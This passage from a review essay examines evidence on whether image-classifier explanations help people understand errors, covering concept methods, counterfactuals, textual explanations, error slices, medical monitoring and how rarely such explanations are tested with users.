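For features with negative values, VisionLogic uses the highest value as the threshold and reverses the inequality. Such a rule detects a feature but doesn't show what it looks like, so VisionLogic has to connect the feature to part of the image. It makes a Grad-CAM map for the feature, draws boxes around the brightest areas, and blurs the image inside them. If the feature drops below its threshold, the rule no longer holds and VisionLogic accepts the boxes. Otherwise, it includes weaker areas of the map and tries again. If no boxes pass this test, it repeats the search with a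 second attribution method.

The blurring gives evidence of cause and effect, but the boxes are not very precise. In a sample of 100 images, the method found a region for 90% of the ResNet-50's rules, and the typical region covered 46% of the image. Geng and colleagues also tried randomly placed rectangles of about the same size, which switched off 81% of the rules, although the typical successful one was larger, at 61% of the image. Blurring half of a photograph will often remove something that a feature needs, wherever the blur falls.

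For the user study, Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people on Prolific, a website for research participants, and kept the 465 who passed the screening. Each person saw VisionLogic, CRAFT or ACE explanations, maps unrelated to the classifier, or no explanation. The explanations from all three concept methods were shown as boxes on the images. The tasks used images of huskies and wolves, kit foxes and red foxes, and otters and beavers, which replaced the leaves. The last row below is an estimate, calculated by dividing the published accuracies by the utility scores.

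| | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic, utility score | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| CRAFT, utility score | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy without explanations | about 68% | about 89% | about 85% |

With the huskies, people using VisionLogic did better than people without explanations (p = 0.03). With the otters and beavers, they did better than people using ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than people without explanations (p = 0.16), so the apparent 10% gain could be chance. The otter and beaver task also differs from the one it replaced, because many people can tell the two animals apart and can predict most of a good classifier's answers by naming the animal.

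CRAFT scored 1.53 on the husky task in the earlier study but 0.89 on the same kind of task in Geng and colleagues' study, and the two scores are hard to reconcile. Geng and colleagues reran every method on their own images and replaced CRAFT's usual display with boxes, which may have removed much of what made it useful. In each study, the best concept method was the one the researchers had developed themselves. They did not necessarily treat the other methods unfairly, but a team probably knows best how to present its own. At the very least, CRAFT's score on the huskies depends heavily on the display, the images or the participants.

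### A fox test that may not test errors

People without explanations predicted between 84% and 89% of the fox answers in the three sessions of this study, compared with about 60% in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. The classifier was wrong on half of the images in that original test, and the higher scores suggest that this may no longer have been the case.

Geng and colleagues may have kept this balance. They write in Appendix E that the screening, training and testing phases followed Colin and colleagues exactly, but they never give the share of fox images that the network misclassified.

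If half of the images were misclassified, the correct answers could account for at most 50 of the roughly 85 percentage points. People without any explanation would then have predicted at least 70% of the network's errors, on a pair of animals for which an earlier group had hardly beaten guessing. A more likely possibility is that the network was right on most of the images. For example, if it was right 90% of the time and people named the fox correctly 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, they would agree on 86% of the images:

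$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

In that case, the test mostly measured whether people could recognise foxes. VisionLogic's score of 0.98 would then be very weak evidence of how well it explains errors, because errors made up only a small part of the test.

Even if the images were balanced, the test left little room for improvement. With a baseline of 85%, a perfect score would be only 1.18. The VisionLogic group scored a little under 2 points lower than the group without explanations. The published standard errors give this difference a 95% margin of about 5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 3. The five groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.058). The study therefore gives no sign that concepts help on the foxes, but it does not confirm that they fail.

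### What is left of the where-and-what argument

CRAFT helped most on the huskies, where the snow marked by the map was already nearly the whole rule, and did not help on the foxes, where a map marks the right place without revealing the rule. This counts against the claim that maps fail on errors mainly because they leave out what the network saw. If that claim were right, adding this information should have helped most on the foxes.

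The husky result shows that people benefited from knowing both concepts and locations when the rule was simple. CRAFT concepts without locations gave an accuracy of 84.8%, about the same as Grad-CAM, which gives locations without concepts. The full CRAFT explanation, which gives both, raised accuracy to 94.5%.

But it isn't clear that CRAFT showed people what the fox classifier had detected. In the earlier toy classifier, which scores foxes by ear breadth and fur, the ear's Sobol index is 0.97 for "kit fox" and 0.94 for "red fox", so ear crops would top the list for both animals. A user would learn that ears matter, which a map also shows. It is easier to compare ears and notice their breadth in a set of crops than in a single heatmap, but the user still has to make that comparison.

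VisionLogic suggests that comparing examples from different classes could make an explanation more specific. One ResNet-50 feature responded to both the ears of foxes and the tops of churches. Geng and colleagues suggest that the network reuses the feature because both are triangular. Someone who saw only foxes would probably call it an ear detector, but the churches suggest that it detects a shape. In the user study, however, participants saw boxes on photographs rather than comparisons of this kind. The researchers also based their interpretation of the feature on their own inspection of examples.

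So the argument holds in a weaker form. Showing people typical crops is not enough for them to understand the fox errors, at least in 15 examples. An accurate verbal rule, such as "the network predicts red fox when the ears look narrow", might still work if the network follows a rule simple enough to state. No version of the fox test has given participants such a rule.

### Similar training images and matched patches

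Some tools show people other images and leave them to compare. The simplest shows the training images nearest to the picture in question. A network turns every image into a long list of numbers before it assigns a label, and two images are near each other if their lists are similar. If the neighbours of a misclassified jay are all herons beside water, a developer might suspect that the network relies on the water.

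The user studies tested whether people could spot a classifier's errors, so they do not show that these alternatives help people diagnose the causes. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who were shown similar training images did slightly better on everyday objects but accepted more wrong labels for dogs. The training images all came from the predicted class, so participants could not see whether the picture being classified looked just as much like dogs of the correct breed.

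Matched patches make the comparison more specific by pairing parts of the picture with parts of training images, such as one bird's beak with another's, so people do not have to guess which similarity counts. When Giang Nguyen, Mohammad Reza Taesiri and Anh Nguyen tested classifiers of this kind in 2022, people rejected wrong labels more accurately with matched patches than with whole similar images or the other explanations in the study. This result is encouraging, but it too concerns spotting wrong labels. A person can reject a label because the paired beaks plainly differ without learning why the network matched them.

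Patches can also help people repair classifiers. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies classifiers that first score an image for a set of concepts and then choose a label from those scores. In one of these classifiers, each concept is a group of similar patches from the training images. A person reviews the concepts and removes unwanted ones, such as beaches in a bird classifier.

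Deleting a concept is often not enough, because the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the classifier on reweighted images. They pair each image's label with its scores for the unwanted concepts, make a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels, and train a small model to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled set. The weight of an image is

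$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose waterbirds on beaches are twice as common in the real pairs as in the shuffled ones. Then $\eta$ is 1/3 and each such image gets a weight of 1/2. Waterbirds on grass are rarer in the real pairs than in the shuffled ones, so they get a weight above 1. These weights make the beach less useful for predicting the label when the classifier is retrained. The method also alters some images that have both the label and the unwanted concept, to weaken the link further.

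On datasets with known spurious signals, removing concepts in this way raised the classifier's accuracy by up to 26% on the group of images it had classified least accurately. Results were also strong when a language model rather than a person chose the concepts to remove. The experiments are good evidence that feedback on concepts can repair a biased classifier, but they did not measure whether anyone understood a particular error. The results also depend on the bias appearing as a recognisable concept, which is far more likely for a beach than for a subtle difference between two foxes.

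### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a changed version of a picture that makes the classifier give a different label. If a network calls a kit fox a red fox, and making the ears slightly broader corrects the label, the edited picture shows which part of the image mattered and which property of it. In principle, it supplies the information that an attribution map leaves out.

Most counterfactual methods use a second neural network to produce the edited image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, point out that this explains one black box with another. If the generator both broadens an animal's ears and lightens its fur, perhaps because the two occur together in its training images, the user cannot tell which change the classifier responded to.

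Their own method needs no generator. Suppose a classifier has found no tumour in a brain scan:

1. The method finds the most similar scan that the classifier has labelled "tumour".
2. It looks up a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough to produce the label "tumour" when a mask covers all the others.
3. It places a small rectangle on the first scan and moves the brightness of the pixels inside it step by step towards the values in that set.
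4. If the label does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues made counterfactual images from 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative, some of them wrongly. They measured whether the label changed and how close the new image was to the original. Their method changed labels while staying closer to the original images than methods with generators did. Neither measure shows whether seeing the edited scan would help a doctor explain why a classifier missed a tumour.

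One reason for doubt is that the method sorts the borrowed pixels by brightness and discards their arrangement. It can therefore show that a brighter patch would have produced the label "tumour", but not that a certain shape or texture would have. Another reason is that, by default, the method bases the rectangle's position on where the important pixels were in the other patient's scan. The user can choose the position instead, but a doctor who wants to know why the classifier missed a tumour must then already know where it is.

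A tiny edit may also look meaningless. Kelly and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because a classifier that reports a tumour after a medically irrelevant change has a defect its developers should know about. But such an edit shows only that the classifier is fragile on that scan, and does not let a user predict which other scans the classifier will get wrong.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked 240 people to identify which attributes of computer-drawn images a classifier relied on. People who saw counterfactual images identified some attributes more accurately than people who simply compared images and the classifier's predictions for them, but the two groups did about equally well overall. People who saw concept-based explanations did worse than those who made the simple comparison. The researchers had planted the biases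 in these images, so the study tested bias detection, which is related to diagnosing errors but not the same task. Still, the results suggest that a sophisticated explanation may add little to a well-arranged set of examples.

### Explanations in words

An explanation in words could save users from having to interpret a heatmap or work out what a set of crops has in common. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes a method for producing such explanations, FaithTrace, and applies it to misclassified images.

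FaithTrace starts with 130 candidate phrases for each prediction. A language model writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class alone, and a model that can see the picture writes the other 30. The method then has to connect each phrase to the classifier, which was never trained on language. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in the same space, and fits a linear function that translates the classifier's internal features $z$ into CLIP's. For each phrase, it finds the direction $\hat v$ in which a small change to $z$ would make the image match the phrase better. The phrase's influence is the rate at which the class score changes in that direction:

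$$I = \nabla_z S_c \cdot \hat v$$

FaithTrace outputs the most influential phrases. In one example, a network had labelled a jay "little blue heron". Two earlier methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which fit many birds, while FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background misled the network.

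They also scored the phrases for 100 misclassified images per network. For a ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top three phrases had an average influence of 0.069, about twice that of the best earlier method, and fewer than 1% of its phrases would have lowered the score. But FaithTrace chooses its phrases by their influence, so it is hardly surprising that it scores best on this measure. A second measure takes larger steps in the same directions and shares most of this problem. The main experiments involved no users.

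Influence is also a derivative, so it has the same weakness as a plain gradient map. For the toy classifier, "snowy ground" could rank high as an explanation even for a wolf on grass. This is a risk for FaithTrace because most of its candidate phrases come from the class name and may describe things the image does not contain. "Wetland habitat" is a sensible guess about the jay, but someone would have to check it, for instance by seeing whether the network also mislabels other jays beside water.

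### Groups of errors

A single mistake can have many possible causes. Slice discovery algorithms therefore look for groups of similar images on which a model does badly, and a person then tries to describe what each group has in common. A developer who learns that a model misses stop signs in snow can collect more snowy photographs or delay its use in places with snow, without knowing which pixels caused the errors.

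In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from error groups. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether the images in a group looked alike, or whether someone could describe them. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the description was true of the model.

The study used a model that detects everyday objects in photographs, and counted an error when the model missed an object that was there. Two algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, grouped images by similarity and by the model's errors. Fifteen participants saw 40 groups and described in words where they thought the model did badly. For comparison, they also saw random selections of images the model got wrong, which is roughly what a developer without special tools would look at.

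This produced 180 hypotheses. Each hypothesis described a set of images $\Phi$ within a larger class $D$, such as snowy photographs among all photographs of stop signs. It counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the described images was lower by more than a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \Phi > \tau$$

With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the model would have to be more than 20 percentage points less accurate on stop signs in snow than on stop signs in general. To estimate the gap, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find images that seemed to match each description, confirmed up to 40 of them by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on those. They measured its accuracy on the class as a whole using 100 typical images.

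People were more likely to form correct hypotheses from the algorithms' groups than from random errors. This is the best evidence that a tool aimed directly at errors helped people learn something true about where a model fails, because a hypothesis counted as correct only if it held for a new sample of images. But the study was small and did not compare the groups with attribution maps. Participants also had to say only where the model failed, not why, and missing an object is a different error from confusing two kinds of fox.

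A group of images can look convincing and still suggest a wrong hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images in a group fitted a participant's description and whether the description was correct. Suppose a model detects 70% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. In 1,000 photographs of stop signs, 300 of them snowy, it misses 90 signs in snow and 210 in other conditions. If an algorithm groups the 90 snowy misses together, every image in the group fits the description "stop signs in snow". A person looking at the group would probably blame the snow, even though the model is equally accurate without it.

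Participants also often formed different hypotheses about the same group. One person may notice the snow in a set of photographs and another the distance of the sign, and the group alone does not show who is right. Measuring the model's accuracy on new photographs of snowy scenes and of distant signs can test both hypotheses. The same check would work for a hypothesis suggested by a heatmap, a concept or a phrase such as "wetland habitat".

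## What researchers conclude for explainable AI

The researchers behind these experiments disagree about what should replace attribution maps, and about whether anything needs to.

### Explanations that carry different information

Colin and colleagues want methods that give users new information alongside the maps, and they doubt that maps with better faithfulness scores will help. Müller's review of 68 user studies supports this doubt, since the choice of attribution method and the way the map was drawn made surprisingly little difference to people's performance. The husky task is an exception, as people using Grad-CAM did much better than those using plain gradient maps.

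In a doctoral thesis, Fel argues that users should see attribution maps, concepts and feature visualisations together, because each reveals part of what a network does. Feature visualisation generates an artificial image that activates one part of the network as strongly as possible. A demonstration called LENS combines these methods for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It lists the ten most important concepts for each class and shows each one as a generated image and as crops from real photographs.

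A classifier of French railway signals shows how the tools might work together. The classifier, a ResNet-50, correctly labelled 92% of its test images. The maps fell on the lamps for red, yellow and violet signals, but for correctly labelled white signals they fell elsewhere, in no consistent place. Feature visualisation suggested that the network used the outline of the signal's frame. CRAFT then ranked a shearing effect at the borders of the image as the most important concept for "white". Fel concluded that the edge of the frame mattered, possibly because of a bias in the dataset.

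The maps helped here by showing that something was odd, but tracing this to the frame took two more tools and an expert. The conclusion also rests on looking at pictures. Replacing the borders and counting how many labels change would test it directly.

The maps helped less with signals that the network got wrong. When Fel examined these, people looking at the photographs tended to agree with the network. Some of the official labels were mistaken, and in other photographs odd lighting or a recording fault hid the signal's true colour. These problems were visible in the photographs without a map.

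A user study gives feature visualisation some support. Fel and colleagues showed 174 people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a given output of the network more strongly. People who had seen images from the team's new method chose correctly more often than people who had seen images from an older one, which gave no clear advantage over seeing no images. The study tested whether people could predict the network's responses, but it did not test them on its errors.

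The fox experiment is a serious problem for the whole programme, because people using CRAFT did about as well as they would have by guessing. Fel accepts that the fox task needs more work, and suspects that explanations simplify networks too much. LENS contains more than 10,000 concepts, far more than the number of features in the layer it describes. Fel counts this as a strength in the thesis, but also warns that an explanation can be complete and still too complicated to use. People who could not predict the fox classifier from a few concepts may not do better with more of them.

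### A narrower job for attribution maps

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that finding unknown spurious signals may require "a completely different paradigm of methods" designed for that purpose, but they do not describe one. They acknowledge that they tested only three kinds of explanation, and only on image classifiers, so an existing method of another kind might already do better.

For now, researchers would let engineers use maps to confirm a suspicion that a classifier relies on a visible signal. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the hospital tag in knee X-rays should draw maps for X-rays that have the tag, and for the class it appeared with in the training data. Maps of untagged X-rays, or maps for another class, do not test the suspicion.

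Even this use has a weakness, because the maps also marked the tag for classifiers that did not rely on it. An engineer who already suspects the tag can test it without a map by pasting it onto untagged X-rays and counting how many labels switch, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their own biased classifiers. This test is harder to run for something like a patient's age, which she cannot paste onto an X-ray.

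So a map would be most useful earlier, for giving the engineer the idea to paste in a tag. Developers have described using maps this way in interviews, but the evidence is weakest for this step. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, users who had not been warned did not clearly reject the biased classifier. Müller, citing 2022 work by Balayn and colleagues, warns that people may misjudge which features matter to the model.

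Müller concludes that the maps' value depends on what a task requires of the user, and does not reject them in general. The review mentions a related proposal by Fok and Weld (2023) that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. This fits much of the evidence. When a map marks a copyright notice on a photograph of a horse, the obvious check is to remove the notice, but a map that marks a fox's head gives the user nothing to check.

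### Explanations as engineering tools

A stricter standard, drawn from engineering, is that an explanation method should help someone find or repair a fault they would otherwise have missed. To meet it, the method has to be more useful than simply looking at test images and the classifier's answers. A map shows how the classifier treated one image, and provides little information about images unlike those the engineer has already examined. The leaf experiment gives some reason to take the simpler approach seriously, since the lead of people with plain gradient maps shrank as everyone saw more examples.

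Casper, Li and colleagues came close to this standard by planting triggers in classifiers, so they knew exactly what a useful map should mark. They compared each map with the true position of the trigger, pixel by pixel. Of 16 attribution methods, only occlusion consistently matched that position better than a blank map did. This is a hard test because a trigger covers only a small part of the picture. A blank map is therefore right about nearly every pixel, and a map that marks the trigger along with a few other places can easily score worse.

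Attribution has been useful for an engineering task at least once, with text. Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2022 that highlighting influential words helped people rewrite passages so that a language classifier got them wrong. The work took a lot of human effort, and it found new failures only close to passages people already had.

The engineering standard does not suit every purpose. A botanist who learns from a classifier which leaf veins to look at benefits even if nobody repairs the classifier. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a similar exception in *Position*. They criticise methods that promise to be useful to particular people, but exempt research that studies the inside of networks mainly for scientific understanding.

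### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 for models built so that people can follow their reasoning. The toy wolf classifier is an example. Its explanation must be faithful because the two coefficients are the whole calculation.

Designers of image classifiers have tried to get some of this advantage. Some networks classify a picture by its similarity to stored prototypes, so a user can see which known examples it resembles. Others, including networks by Böhle and colleagues that Fel describes, compute a fresh set of weights $w(x)$ for every image and multiply the pixels by them:

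$$S(x) = w(x)^{T} x$$

The weights account for the score exactly, as the coefficients do in the toy classifier. But these weights change from one image to the next, whereas the toy classifier's coefficients are the same for every photograph. An exact explanation of why the network labelled one photograph of a fox as it did may therefore not help a user predict its label for another.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, acknowledge this. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but accept that explaining a finished model is often the only option.

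Calling a model interpretable does not show that people understand it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found papers that treated tests with people as unnecessary because the model was explainable by design. Some of these models had input from domain experts, but earlier research found that such experts can vastly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped create.

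### Medicine

Chapagai and colleagues note that international consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six guiding principles. The principle is too general to settle whether showing a heatmap beside each prediction is enough. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that such heatmaps should not reassure anyone, because explanations produced after the fact cannot establish that a prediction is right for an individual patient. In one experiment, clinicians followed a biased model even though its maps highlighted bone. This illustrates the danger, although the maps did not make things measurably worse.

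Chapagai and colleagues conclude from their radiograph study that hospitals should monitor a classifier by its confidence. Keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. This safeguard is modest, but no rule based on the maps worked at every site.

Chapagai and colleagues also found a failure that no map could have exposed. The convolutional network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the hospital where it was trained, but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford X-rays with oedema above most of those without it, but its scores rarely reached the threshold set at the first hospital. Heatmaps that accompany reported findings can't reveal cases the network doesn't report. The remedy is to reset the thresholds using labelled X-rays from the new hospital, which they think is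 a better use of those X-rays than calibrating a check on the maps.

Ghassemi and colleagues' argument concerns individual patients, so it does not rule out using maps to monitor a classifier over many patients. The results for this use are mixed. For five of the six findings that could be compared, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the original hospital, a change that a monitoring program could detect. The vision transformer's maps, however, became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A shift is therefore a sign that the images or patients differ in some way, but it does not show whether the predictions have become less reliable.

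Researchers also need to test explanations of medical AI with the people who will use them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) argues that comparing explanations with correct answers is not enough, because how well an explanation works depends on the user and the setting as well as the model.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

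Suh and colleagues found that very few papers on explainable AI test it with people. They searched a database of publications and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. A narrower search found 253 that also seemed to mention testing with people. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had actually done such tests.

That figure is probably much too low. The narrower search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. They also criticise the quality of the tests they did find. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and in many, researchers asked people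 little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The 11% is a rough figure. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If the model were wrong 12% of the time on every question, errors alone could produce about as many user studies as the survey found, although whether a paper tested people is probably one of the easier questions to answer.

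An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers, but its sample and those of the two later counts differ too much to show whether practice has changed over time.

Practitioners rarely run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used attribution. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Four had run a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 26 found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The explanations may have helped, but people who like them were probably more willing to answer the survey.

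Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, and that researchers should first say whom an explanation is for, what it claims about the model and how the claim could be shown to be false. They argue that explainability can't rely on trial and error ahead of theory, as deep learning did, because it has no comparable benchmarks on which everyone can see progress. The prediction test of Colin and colleagues could become such a benchmark, but CRAFT scored very differently on two versions of the husky task, which suggests that the test does not yet give a stable ranking.

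Elisha and colleagues start from the user's question. They sort questions by whether they name an alternative ("Why a sports car?" or "Why a sports car and not a convertible?") and by whether they concern one class or a whole group, such as cars. They then propose a faithfulness score for each of four kinds of question that existing measures neglect. Suppose a map is meant to answer "Why kit fox and not red fox?" The test blacks out the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels that the map marks most strongly, which gives an image $x_\alpha$, and computes

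$$\text{score} = \text{area under } \big[P_{\text{red fox}}(x_\alpha) - P_{\text{kit fox}}(x_\alpha)\big] \text{ as } \alpha \text{ goes from } 0.1 \text{ to } 0.9$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.7 for kit fox and 0.2 for red fox. The red fox probability minus the kit fox probability is then −0.5. If blacking out the ears changes the probabilities to 0.3 for kit fox and 0.5 for red fox, the difference rises to 0.2, which is evidence that the ears made kit fox more likely relative to red fox. A conventional deletion test would record only the fall in the kit fox probability from 0.7 to 0.3, and blacking out a region that matters equally for both foxes could produce the same fall.

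On ImageNet, the best method for a ResNet-50 scored 46.2 on questions about a whole group of classes and 5.4 on questions about one class against the rest of its group. Elisha and colleagues infer that distinctions between closely related classes are harder to explain. That would fit the fox example, but the two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap is weak evidence for this inference.

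These scores measure how the network responds, so they cannot show whether a map helps the user, even when the map is relevant to the user's question.
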